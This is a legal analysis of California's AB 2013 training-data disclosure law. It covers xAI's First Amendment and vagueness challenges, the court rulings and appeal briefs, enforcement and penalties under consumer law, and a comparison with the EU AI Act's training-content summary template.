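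Later panels have been less willing to uphold compelled disclosures. Sokhansanj and Arnold cite decisions against required warnings that acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, may cause cancer. The judges thought the scientific disagreement made those warnings controversial, even though acrylamide is not a partisan issue. The Ninth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses assess the risks their products pose to children, reasoning that the businesses would have to "opine on" which content was harmful.

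The test largely settles the outcome in these cases, and judges choose it partly by looking at what a company would have to say and how uncomfortable that would be. Those facts would also matter when they apply the test. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be separating disclosures that explain how a product works from those that call it harmful or undercut the company's own message. AB 2013 falls mostly into the first, more acceptable group. It doesn't prescribe wording or require developers to call their data dangerous.

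### xAI's argument

xAI begins with content. AB 2013 gives developers a list of subjects and orders them to address each one, so the company argues that the law dictates what they say and triggers strict scrutiny. That is correct as a starting point, but it would be equally true of a nutrition label. The argument succeeds only if AB 2013's summaries fall outside the exception for commercial speech.

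xAI next argues that the law favors certain viewpoints, which courts treat as an especially serious defect. It relies partly on the exemptions for security, aircraft and national defense. By sparing those developers, xAI says, California has decided that some ideas are important enough to keep secret, while others, such as the training data for a creative-writing model, are not.

This argument is weak. The exemptions distinguish between systems by what they do, and exempting a program that helps fly a plane but not one that writes stories doesn't favor one viewpoint over another. The Supreme Court has warned that distinctions based on purpose can disguise discrimination between ideas, but there is little sign of that here. xAI could use the exemptions more effectively to argue that the law is badly tailored, since if California thinks the public needs this information, it should explain why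 it exempted anyone. California could reply that ordinary consumers rarely use the exempt systems.

The evidence about bias is stronger. An August 2024 Senate analysis described disclosure as a way to "identify and mitigate biases" and mentioned "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". xAI argues that a model's conclusions come from its data. If a state makes a company publish its data sources so that critics can look for bias, the state puts indirect pressure on the model's output. A developer might drop a collection of political essays to avoid criticism.

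Such pressure is possible, but none of the twelve items mentions bias. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, notes in a commentary that the statute covers the sources and technical characteristics of the data and doesn't require reports on bias or measures against it. Almost any disclosure can lead to criticism. A manufacturer that has to list sugar as an ingredient may use less of it, but courts don't usually regard the label as censorship.

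xAI's last step is meant to win even under intermediate scrutiny. The company repeats its complaint that the summaries help competitors more than consumers, and adds that reports from people who have tested a chatbot would tell consumers more than a description of its data. xAI already publishes model cards, which describe how its models perform. It also argues that covering models few people still use shows how poorly the law fits its purpose.

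The motion exaggerates the law's demands by referring to an "exhaustive list of the raw datasets", since AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary. The motion also claims both that a summary would tell consumers nothing and that it would let rivals copy Grok. These claims are in some tension, though the fact that experts can learn more than laypeople from a short description partly reconciles them. But journalists and researchers can interpret the summaries for consumers.

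California has a similar problem. To rebut the claim that the law is burdensome, the state emphasizes how general the summaries can be. But the more general they are, the harder it is to show that they directly advance consumers' interests, as *Central Hudson* requires. The vague summaries developers have posted so far could therefore help xAI.

### Judge Bernal's reasoning

In March 2026, Judge Bernal rejected the request for strict scrutiny. In the passages of his order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, he reasoned that the Ninth Circuit has treated some compelled disclosures as commercial speech even though they didn't propose a transaction, because they gave information to people who were considering one. He found that AB 2013 does the same because it helps people choose between xAI's model and another company's. For example, a consumer might want to know whether a model had learned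 from certain medical data before relying on its medical answers, which is not a political concern.

Bernal answered the argument about bias by pointing out that the phrase about "data riddled with" biases came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, not a legislator. This doesn't account for the analysis's other phrase about identifying and mitigating biases. His argument from the statute's text was stronger, because the statute contains no plan to regulate or censor models because of their data. He accepted that some people might choose a model by the political slant of its sources, and thought they were entitled to.

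His reasoning about commercial speech fits xAI well, since it sells access to Grok and competes for customers. It fits some other developers less well, such as the student who fine-tunes an open-weight model and gives it away, because her summary would hardly inform a commercial transaction. But xAI challenged the law under the First Amendment only as it applies to xAI, so it can't win by pointing to her situation.

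Bernal then had to choose between the milder tests. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual, noncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer*, but he declined to use that test because the Supreme Court has so rarely applied it outside misleading advertising. His order attributes the request for *Zauderer* to xAI, probably by mistake, since xAI had asked for strict scrutiny.

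Bernal's choice of *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer* is hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* isn't limited to preventing deception. A district judge in California has to follow that holding. Bernal thought *Central Hudson* fitted the existing cases better, and may have been thinking of the 2025 decision in *Stolfi*, in which the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to Oregon's reporting law for drugmakers.

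Under *Central Hudson*, Bernal found that xAI's argument "strains credulity" because it implied that no consumer could use information about training data. But he also wrote that evidence might later show that high-level summaries have little value for important decisions, or that the law demands more than transparency requires. Consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood that a preliminary injunction requires.

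The ruling therefore lets California enforce AB 2013 against xAI for now, but it doesn't establish that the law is constitutional. If the case continued under *Central Hudson*, both sides could offer evidence that Bernal didn't have in March, such as surveys of what readers understand from the summaries or testimony from businesses about how they choose models. Such evidence is unlikely soon, because Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal is over, according to Popular AI.

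Bernal's handling of the burden of proof may be the most vulnerable part of the order. Under *Central Hudson*, the state has to justify its law, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that the burdens at the preliminary injunction stage "track the burdens at trial". If the record was insufficient to show whether AB 2013 is more extensive than necessary, Bernal arguably should have counted that gap against California, but he counted it against xAI. California could answer that courts accept common sense as part of a state's justification in commercial speech cases, and that it is common sense that buyers may want to know what a product is made from.

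### The briefs on appeal

xAI took the ruling to the Ninth Circuit as case No. 26-1591. Its opening brief calls the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied in July that AB 2013 requires facts to help consumers choose among generative models. "That is classic commercial speech," the state wrote, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

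xAI's main point is that its summary doesn't propose a transaction. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI presents this as the definition of commercial speech, citing *United States v. United Foods* (2001). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, points out that the sentence xAI quotes says commercial speech is "usually defined" that way. The word "usually" leaves room for other kinds, and the Ninth Circuit has recognized some of them. But the Supreme Court hasn't said how far the category extends, so a higher court could still accept xAI's reading.

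xAI also argues that it can't be engaged in commercial speech when it isn't speaking at all. On this view, *Central Hudson* lets a state restrict an advertisement and *Zauderer* lets it correct one, but neither lets it make a company communicate with customers when the company would rather stay silent. xAI adds that it has no economic motive to publish the summary. The supporters respond in their brief that tobacco companies have no economic motive to publish health warnings, and that a disclosure law would be pointless if it covered only what companies were eager to disclose. This is a good answer to the argument about motive but a less complete answer to the one about silence, because a health warning usually accompanies a product or an advertisement, while AB 2013 requires a separate web page.

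*Stolfi* is the precedent that xAI most needs to avoid. xAI argues that Oregon's drugmakers report to a state agency, which then publishes the information, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public themselves. The distinction has some merit, because people are more likely to attribute a statement to a company when it appears on the company's website. In practice, though, few would take these disclosure pages for advocacy, since the title of OpenAI's page, for example, includes the number of the statute.

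xAI's comparison with *X Corp.* rests on two of the twelve items. A developer must describe how its datasets further the system's intended purpose, and the purpose of any cleaning. The company sees these as demands for explanation, like the demand that social media companies explain their moderation policies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that nobody disputes why developers clean data.

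That reply is slightly too simple, because a developer might filter out political extremism, and explaining why could involve contested judgments. But the developer can choose its own words and keep them general. xAI described its purpose as building models that are "maximally truth-seeking", an opinion that California did not ask for. If a court objected to the two items, it could block them and leave the other ten in force, provided the rest of the law could work without them.

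The parties also disagree about *Zauderer*. xAI argues that it covers only disclosures that correct misleading advertisements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites *CTIA* and decisions from several other appeals courts that apply it more widely, including to country-of-origin labels on meat. The group says that xAI has dropped its argument that the required disclosures are controversial or not factual. If so, the Ninth Circuit would have little reason not to apply *Zauderer* unless it abandoned *CTIA*. A three-judge panel normally can't overrule that decision, so doing so would take a larger panel of the court or the Supreme Court.

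Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported that the state also claimed "an important governmental interest" in transparency. According to Popular AI, one of the state's arguments is that disclosure helps people see where a system's biases or limitations might come from. Buyers can legitimately want information for that reason, but the argument is slightly risky for California because xAI says the law's real purpose is the search for bias. The state can reduce that risk by treating bias as a flaw that each customer judges for herself, as Bernal did.

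In its September reply, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This argument supports its trade-secret claim more than its speech claim. A disclosure can harm a company commercially and still be factual and uncontroversial, though the harm could count as an undue burden.

### Supporters of the law

Several groups filed briefs for California in July 2026. The most interesting is the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, because its main work is defending free speech. On its case page, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute calls for a relaxed standard for laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate. It argues that AB 2013 meets that standard and doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. In a statement about the brief, *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are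 built*, the institute asks the Ninth Circuit to affirm Bernal's ruling on the First Amendment claim.

Contrary to xAI, the institute argues that the First Amendment supports disclosure, because it protects listeners as well as speakers and a few large companies control most of what the public can learn about generative AI. The institute says that transparency laws help users decide as both "consumers and citizens". Including citizens broadens the case for disclosure, but the milder tests depend on the summaries serving commercial transactions, so California is safer emphasizing consumers.

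Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology gives more specific examples. A parent may care whether a chatbot's training data came from collections known to contain child sexual abuse images, and a financial adviser may need to know enough about an analytical tool to meet her duties to clients. The group also argues that xAI can't compare training data to ingredients for its trade-secret claim and then reject the comparison here. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a secret recipe is also a list of ingredients, but the comparison makes it harder for xAI to deny that the summary contains product information.

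AI researchers joined the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence in another brief, described in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They argue that nobody can properly assess a generative model without basic information about its training data, because undisclosed data can contain personal information, illegal material or material that overlaps with the tests used to measure the model. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, also joined a brief and warned that governing AI will become much harder if developers can use the First Amendment to withhold basic facts.

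These briefs explain well why people might want to know about training data, but they are less helpful on whether AB 2013's summaries provide that information. A summary that never names a dataset won't tell the parent whether a developer used LAION-5B. This could matter a great deal under *Central Hudson*, but it may not under *Zauderer*, which requires only that the law be reasonably related to its purpose.

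### The hearing of 18 November

Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the appeal. Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, which is the least settled part of California's theory. Her question doesn't show how she will vote, because judges often put hard questions to the side they expect to support.

If a disclosure counts as commercial speech whenever it informs someone who might buy a product, a state could require almost anything. xAI made this point in its Supreme Court brief by listing facts that shoppers might like to know, including how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag and how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. Both facts concern things for sale, and disclosing either would reduce sellers' advantage over buyers.

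California could offer several limits. It could say that the information must describe the product itself, which would exclude the bankers' hours, and that it must be factual and bear on how well or safely the product works, which would exclude the policy on handbags. *Zauderer*'s rule against undue burdens is another limit, at least on demands that would discourage a company from speaking. AB 2013 fits fairly comfortably within all of these, except that its items on copyright and licensing concern how a developer obtained its data more than how the product performs. To defend those items, the state would have to argue that buyers care about legal risk, as some businesses do.

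AB 2013's open-ended phrase "including, but not limited to" makes it harder to decide whether the disclosures it requires are uncontroversial. A court can judge the twelve facts the law specifies, but not facts that California hasn't asked for yet. The state's defense would be stronger if it told the court that it treats the twelve items as the full list.

### What each ruling would mean

The Ninth Circuit, which had not ruled by late November 2026, can decide for itself which legal test applies, and a published opinion would bind federal trial judges throughout the western states. These are the most likely outcomes:

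| Ruling | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on other AI disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm under *Zauderer* | The First Amendment claim would be very hard to win | States could require plain facts about AI products with some confidence |
| Affirm under *Central Hudson* | The case would return to Bernal for evidence about how useful and how extensive the summaries are | States would need good reasons for each thing they require |
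| Send the case back because Bernal used the wrong test or burden | The law would probably stay in force while he reconsidered | Little would change beyond the point corrected |
| Reverse under strict scrutiny | California probably couldn't enforce the law against xAI during the lawsuit | Many public disclosure laws would be open to challenge |

A victory for xAI wouldn't immediately free other developers from the law. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges generally can't extend an injunction beyond the plaintiffs. OpenAI or Google would have to bring its own case, but it could rely on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and would probably win quickly. California might also decide that enforcing the law against everyone except xAI was unfair or not worth the effort.

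California could win this appeal and still have a weaker legal basis for future laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that legal experts fear this result. For instance, the court might accept that AB 2013 regulates commercial speech only because the summaries it requires are brief and cover technical items. It could then add that laws requiring a company to explain its decisions face strict scrutiny. That statement wouldn't decide xAI's case, but companies would cite it in later challenges.

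SB 53, the state's catastrophic-risk law, is the most obvious candidate for that next case. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. Much of that involves judgment, and a developer's explanation of why it considers a model safe enough to release is closer to an opinion than "our datasets contain trillions of tokens" is. The Ninth Circuit's decision on reports about risks to children is an unfavorable precedent for such a law.

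SB 53 has its own advantages, however. A framework that a developer wrote and follows resembles the existing terms of service that the *X Corp.* court thought might be commercial speech. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets, which helps show that it requires no more disclosure than necessary. And preventing a catastrophe is a stronger interest than informing shoppers, so SB 53 would have a better chance than AB 2013 of surviving strict scrutiny. A broad ruling for xAI would hurt SB 53 but not necessarily defeat it, and a ruling for California on the ground that AB 2013 requires plain facts about training data wouldn't fully protect it.

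New York's RAISE Act has requirements similar to SB 53's. The Ninth Circuit's decision wouldn't bind courts in New York. The federal appeals court there has applied *Zauderer* beyond deceptive advertising since a 2001 case about labels on products containing mercury. LawAI warns that if courts adopted xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer*, it would threaten both AI laws and could also threaten ordinary disclosure rules in other industries.

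California's climate disclosure laws raise the same issue. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the court suspended SB 261 in November 2025 but let SB 253 proceed, and heard argument on both in January 2026. This treatment fits a distinction between measurements, such as emissions, and judgments, such as assessments of financial risk. AB 2013's requirements are mostly closer to measurements, although training data summaries lack the standard unit that emissions reports have.

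Sokhansanj and Arnold recommend that legislators require facts instead of judgments, connect each disclosure to a product, and let companies avoid the government's framing of contested issues. That would make a law easier to defend but limit what the public could learn. For example, a state could more safely ask a developer which datasets it used than whether it thought they were biased, though both answers would be useful to a researcher studying bias.

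The Supreme Court could change all of this if it hears the drug-pricing case, which it hasn't yet agreed to do. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists the petition's first question as whether a reporting requirement receives and survives intermediate scrutiny so long as it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. If the Court ruled for the drugmakers by defining commercial speech narrowly, xAI could renew its request for an injunction even after losing in the Ninth Circuit. A ruling that Oregon's law fails because it requires explanations of prices would help xAI much less, since only two of AB 2013's twelve items require a developer to explain anything.

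## Enforcement and the claim that the law is too vague

AB 2013 specifies what developers must publish, but it names no agency to enforce the duty and sets no fine for violating it, as Perkins Coie pointed out soon after Newsom signed the bill. It also provides no template for a summary and no period in which a developer can correct a bad one. The Legislature did include enforcement provisions in the AI Transparency Act, which Newsom signed the same month. That act sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation, counts each day as a separate violation and lists the officials who may sue.

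The Assembly privacy committee's consultant noticed the gap in April 2024 and predicted that enforcement would probably rely on California's Unfair Competition Law.

### The Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The word "unlawful" allows a prosecutor to sue a business for breaking almost any other law, including one with no penalty of its own. A prosecutor could therefore sue a company that offered a chatbot to Californians without the required summary.

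The attorney general, county district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue. They can ask a court to order a company to post a summary, return money it obtained unlawfully, and pay civil penalties. xAI sued only the attorney general, and the injunction it requested would bind him, his employees, his agents and his successors. It is arguable whether the injunction would also stop a district attorney, since district attorneys are elected separately but work under the attorney general's supervision.

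California's Unfair Competition Law may not apply to some developers that AB 2013 covers. California appeals courts have held that public bodies aren't "persons" who can be sued under it, so a city that launched a chatbot without publishing a summary of its training data would risk little. A student who gives away a fine-tuned model could argue that doing so isn't a business practice.

Private lawsuits are possible but difficult. When the Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked for a clause ruling them out, the consultant replied that bills generally say what people may or must do and don't list actions that nobody is meant to take. That drafting rule is sensible but doesn't fully answer the coalition, because private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law too. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers sue under that law for alleged violations of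 a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed the statute's own right to sue.

The main obstacle is a rule that voters adopted in 2004. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property as a result of the violation:

- *A paying subscriber* might qualify if she can show that she wouldn't have bought the service had the developer disclosed what it was trained on.
- *A user of a free chatbot* has usually lost no money.
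- *A novelist* whose book the developer copied may have lost a license fee, but the copying caused that loss, not the missing summary.

A private plaintiff who wins can get a court order and her money back, but not damages or civil penalties. Few people would sue over a $20 subscription, although a class action could combine many such claims.

### What a missing summary could cost

Section 17206 of the Business and Professions Code allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. It doesn't define what counts as one violation, so courts choose a method to suit the case. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), the trial judge calculated penalties by the day for misleading price comparisons on a website, and an appeals court upheld the total of about $6.8 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the courts counted individual misleading communications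 about surgical mesh, and the penalty came to about $302 million.

Suppose Quillfish, the fictional maker of lesson software, releases its new version on 1 June 2026 and posts no summary until 9 September, 100 days later. In that time, 60,000 Californians use the product and 8,000 of them pay for it.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The release | 1 | $2,500 |
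| Each missing item | 12 | $30,000 |
| Each day | 100 | $250,000 |
| Each paying customer in California | 8,000 | $20 million |
| Each user in California | 60,000 | $150 million |

Only the $2,500 ceiling and Quillfish's failure to post on time are certain. A court would probably accept that breaking AB 2013 is "unlawful" business conduct, but no court has yet had to decide this.

How a court would count violations is much less predictable. AB 2013 requires a summary before each release, which suggests one violation per release. A prosecutor would argue that Quillfish broke the law every day it offered the product, and *Overstock* gives some support for counting days. Counting customers is harder to justify, because courts that counted people were usually dealing with false statements those people had read or heard, and customers can't read a summary that was never posted. Counting items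 looks weakest, because the law treats the summary as one document.

The court would then set an amount for each violation, considering how serious, persistent and deliberate the conduct was, and what the company can afford. At $500 a day, Quillfish would owe $50,000. A developer that posted promptly after a warning could expect to pay less, even though the law gives it no right to a warning.

If judges count each day without a summary as a separate violation, a full year would bring a penalty of at most $912,500, which could ruin a small start-up but would hardly matter to a large developer such as OpenAI. A court order would put more pressure on a large company, because intentionally disobeying an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000, and the law expressly counts each day of disobedience as a separate violation. Prosecutors have four years to sue,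 so a developer that missed the deadline of 1 January 2026 can be sued until the end of 2029.

### False and misleading summaries

A developer that posts a false summary may break other laws as well. California's False Advertising Law prohibits untrue or misleading statements made to sell a product if the seller knew or should have known they were wrong. It allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, in addition to the first. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive business practices. The attorney general has used both California statutes before, in his 2023 lawsuit against Meta over children's use of its platforms.

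If Quillfish wrote that it had licensed all its photographs when it had scraped half of them, a prosecutor could prove the statement false from the company's own records. Proving that "the datasets may include protected material" was false would be much harder, so the extra liability for false statements gives developers another reason to be vague. xAI's assertion that it has "the necessary rights" to use its datasets is riskier than its rivals' wording, because a copyright ruling against the company could contradict it.

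A summary can also mislead by omission. A prosecutor might bring a case against a developer that trained on a pirated library but listed "publicly available internet data". The developer would reply that the law requires only a high-level summary, and a court could decide either way.

### The budget request

The governor's budget for 2025–26 proposed one position at the California Department of Justice for AB 2013, costing $340,000 in the first year and $329,000 a year after that. According to the Assembly Budget Committee (2025), the money would let the department investigate and bring enforcement actions against developers that didn't comply. The request was part of a package of nine positions and about $2.2 million for eight new laws, on subjects including medical debt and addictive social media feeds.

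Lawmakers had passed AB 2013 as a "non-fiscal" bill, meaning they didn't expect it to cost the state anything significant. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on the budget, found that the department had requested funding for five bills passed this way. The department blamed timing and said it had eventually supplied cost estimates for all five. The analysts raised no objection, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025).

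The money would come from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which holds penalties from earlier cases and pays for consumer protection work. The Senate agenda projected a balance of $361.8 million in the fund at the end of 2025–26, more than a thousand times the sum requested for AB 2013, so a lack of money doesn't explain the small request. One person could check whether well-known developers had posted summaries and compare them with the twelve items. Finding out whether the summaries were true would take engineers, and suing a large company would take a team of lawyers.

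In March 2025, staff in both houses recommended holding the request open, which postponed the decision. The figures are therefore the amounts the governor requested and may differ from what the state has spent. In November 2026, Popular AI still referred only to a request.

The attorney general may be able to draw on other staff. Loring (2026) reports in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a commentary for Jones Walker, that Rob Bonta has started an AI accountability program to build expertise in his office. SB 69 would have required a similar program and an annual public report, but a committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, according to CalMatters. Bonta therefore does not have to report to the Legislature on how much of his program's time goes to training data.

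### Enforcement to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a lawsuit, settlement or warning letter from the attorney general under AB 2013. His office also does not appear to have explained how detailed a summary must be. Its general legal advisory on AI, issued in January 2025, mentions the law only briefly. On 30 November 2026, Popular AI still described enforcement as something a developer "could face". Prosecutors often investigate confidentially, so there may be undisclosed inquiries.

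Loring writes that the law is "being actively enforced" but doesn't cite a case. He is right that the duty is in force and that the attorney general's office has been active on AI more generally. The office has been investigating xAI over sexually explicit images that people generated without the subjects' consent, which is separate from AB 2013.

California has also refused to rule out suing xAI. This helped the company establish standing, because the Ninth Circuit treats such a refusal as enough to make the threat of enforcement credible, according to PPC Land (2026). A promise not to sue over the summary xAI had already posted might have ended the case early, but it would also have made that summary a model for every other developer.

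### 100 words or 100 pages

xAI argues that the law's lack of clarity is itself unconstitutional. The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to punish people under a law too vague to follow. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court described two ways a law can fail. It may not give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits, or it may have so few standards that it invites seriously discriminatory enforcement.

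Courts don't require laws to be perfectly precise. They tolerate more vagueness in civil laws that regulate businesses, which can ask lawyers for advice, than in criminal laws. They are stricter when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure of the limits may avoid saying things they have a right to say. AB 2013 is a business regulation that compels speech, so the state can argue for the more lenient standard and challengers can argue for the stricter one.

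In its January 2026 motion, xAI said it had no way to know whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. It gave several examples:

- *Datasets and data points.* The company couldn't tell whether to describe each collection it had taken from a website, and each byte in it, or only broad categories such as public information on the internet.
- *Purpose.* It didn't know whether it had to reveal how it values individual datasets, or could simply write that the data makes its models more effective.
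- *Copyright.* It didn't know whether "yes" or "no" was enough.
- *Further items.* It didn't know what else the open-ended list might require.

xAI also complained that the law refers to data used in both "training" and "development", and said the second group is much larger. The company warned that developers unsure of their duty might disclose too much, or drop datasets that they feared California would consider biased.

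The complaint about copyright is the weakest, since that item plainly calls for a yes or a no. The complaint about length isn't much stronger. Many valid laws require a "reasonable" or "clear" notice without setting a word count, and OpenAI covered its systems in about 270 words. xAI has a better argument about how much detail the law requires. A developer may know that it must disclose its sources but not whether "licensed technical records" is enough or whether it has to name the supplier. It risks a penalty if it discloses too little and may permanently give away a secret if it discloses too much.

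California's lawyers told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 calls for high-level descriptions, according to Popular AI. Developers are therefore very unlikely to have to write 100 pages, but the minimum they must write is still unclear.

### Judge Bernal's ruling on vagueness

Bernal found in March 2026 that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win this claim. In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, he accepted that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but pointed out that a precise list of required information follows it. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and hadn't alleged that the term was ambiguous by the industry's standards. The list is open-ended, but the Ninth Circuit has held that a law isn't vague merely because it fails to set out factors. Bernal reasoned that if a law with no list can be clear enough,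 one with a partial list probably is too.

Bernal's point about "dataset" is less convincing than it first appears. xAI had difficulty deciding where one dataset ends and the next begins, and using the word in a complaint doesn't resolve that. A person can talk about neighborhoods in Los Angeles without being able to say how many there are. Similarly, the list tells developers which subjects to cover but not in how much detail. Bernal's reasoning works better against the claim that developers have no idea what the law requires.

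The judge put off deciding how "training" differs from "development" because he would need evidence of what lawmakers intended and how the industry uses the words. He understood xAI to be challenging the law only as it applied to the company, so he declined to rule on systems licensed from others. But xAI argued in its motion that the law is vague "both facially and as applied", and a facial challenge is a claim that a law is invalid in all or most of its applications. Unless xAI narrowed its claim at the hearing or in a later filing, the judge left part of it undecided.

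The ruling is provisional, and Bernal wrote that evidence might eventually require a different result. xAI would benefit from a survey showing that engineers disagree about how to count the same datasets, and California from evidence that companies have described their data in similar terms for years. xAI continues to argue on appeal that the law is too vague, according to Popular AI.

### Who bears the cost of unclear rules

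xAI's prediction that uncertainty would make developers disclose too much hasn't come true among the large companies. Their summaries, including xAI's own, are short and general. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they also dropped datasets for fear of criticism.

The unclear wording worries these companies, but it also protects them. If California sued a developer for describing its sources as "publicly available internet data", the developer could reply that this was a reasonable reading of "high-level", that the state had never said otherwise, and that punishing it would be unfair. Judges are reluctant to penalize a business for a reasonable reading of an unclear law. Prosecutors would therefore do better to start with developers that posted nothing or omitted a specific item, such as the dates when datasets were first used. Winning those cases would make the summaries more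 complete, but it would not make developers describe their data in more detail.

Small developers are in a worse position than large ones. A start-up with six employees can't easily pay a lawyer to work out what "data point" means, and it has no official example to copy. It can imitate OpenAI's summary, but nobody in authority has said that summary is good enough.

The attorney general could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a sample summary. AB 2013 doesn't authorize him to write binding rules, but developers would probably follow a sample, and those that did would have a strong defense if a prosecutor sued them. He would first have to decide whether "sources" means names or categories, and xAI's trade-secret claim depends largely on the same choice.

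## How other training-data disclosure rules differ

AB 2013 requires a short public description, does not set a format and leaves penalties to general consumer law. The European Union makes developers complete a standard form, asks them to name some sources and can fine them a percentage of their worldwide revenue. A later California bill, AB 412, would have made developers answer copyright owners who asked about their works.

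### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including free and open-source ones, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. AB 2013 might cover a program that isn't general-purpose, such as one that only restores old photographs.

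The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that providers must use. The form's main purpose is to help people with legal rights in the data, especially copyright holders, exercise those rights. Irwin's main argument for AB 2013 was about consumers choosing between products. This difference may be why the European form requires more information about where the data came from.

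| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets that someone else compiled | A name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest |
| Web pages the provider crawled | The crawler's name, purpose and behavior, the dates, the kinds of sites, and a list of the main domains |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
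| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| User data | Whether the provider used it, and which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, or a description if they aren't on the market |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3 percent of a provider's public data of that type. A provider with 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name any dataset of more than 300 billion tokens, and it can't split a dataset to stay under the limit.

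A provider must list the top 10 percent of the domains it crawled itself, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An illustrator's small personal website probably wouldn't appear on either list, but a large portfolio site where she also posts might. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't listed.

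The domain rule has a large gap because it covers only pages that a provider crawled or had someone crawl for it. A company that took all its web pages from Common Crawl would just name and link to that archive.

AB 2013 requires more than the European form in a few places. The European form has no yes-or-no questions about personal information or copyrighted works, and no question about when the provider first used a dataset. It also allows broad answers on size, with only three ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. Readers can compare providers that choose a range, but a provider can instead give an approximate size for its text in another unit.

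### Secrecy, older models and fines

The Commission dealt with trade secrets by asking for less detail about private sources than about public ones. Providers disclose the least about licensed data, because the rights holders already know about the licenses they signed. A developer that had licensed Halvorsen's elevator repair logs would have to disclose only that it had licensed text. Under AB 2013, it might have to name Halvorsen as one of "the sources or owners".

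The European approach is stricter about the open web, and its domain list would reveal much of what xAI wants to keep secret. But a novelist whose publisher licensed her book to a developer wouldn't learn this from the form, and would have to rely on the publisher to tell her.

The Commission also settled some questions that California left open:

- *Older models.* Providers must publish summaries by 2 August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025. If they can't find some of the information despite their best efforts, they can explain the gap. California's Legislature deleted a similar allowance from AB 2013.
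- *Fine-tuning.* A company that becomes the provider of a model by modifying someone else's describes only the data it added, and names the original model.
- *Shared summaries.* One document can cover several models if its contents would be identical for each. Otherwise they need separate summaries, although one for a modified version can cover just the additional data and link to the original.

Since 2 August 2025, providers of newer models have had to publish by the release date, but the Commission couldn't enforce the rule until a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. If a court counted each day as a violation of AB 2013, the penalties for a year would total less than $1 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market,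 according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but it didn't postpone the disclosure rules.

The Commission's AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the form correctly, and can demand corrections. It won't investigate whether a provider used a particular book or picture.

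### What providers have filed

Few providers complied in the months when the Commission couldn't fine them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four summaries, plus an unlabeled Microsoft file with a similar structure, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, with only a very brief description of its data.

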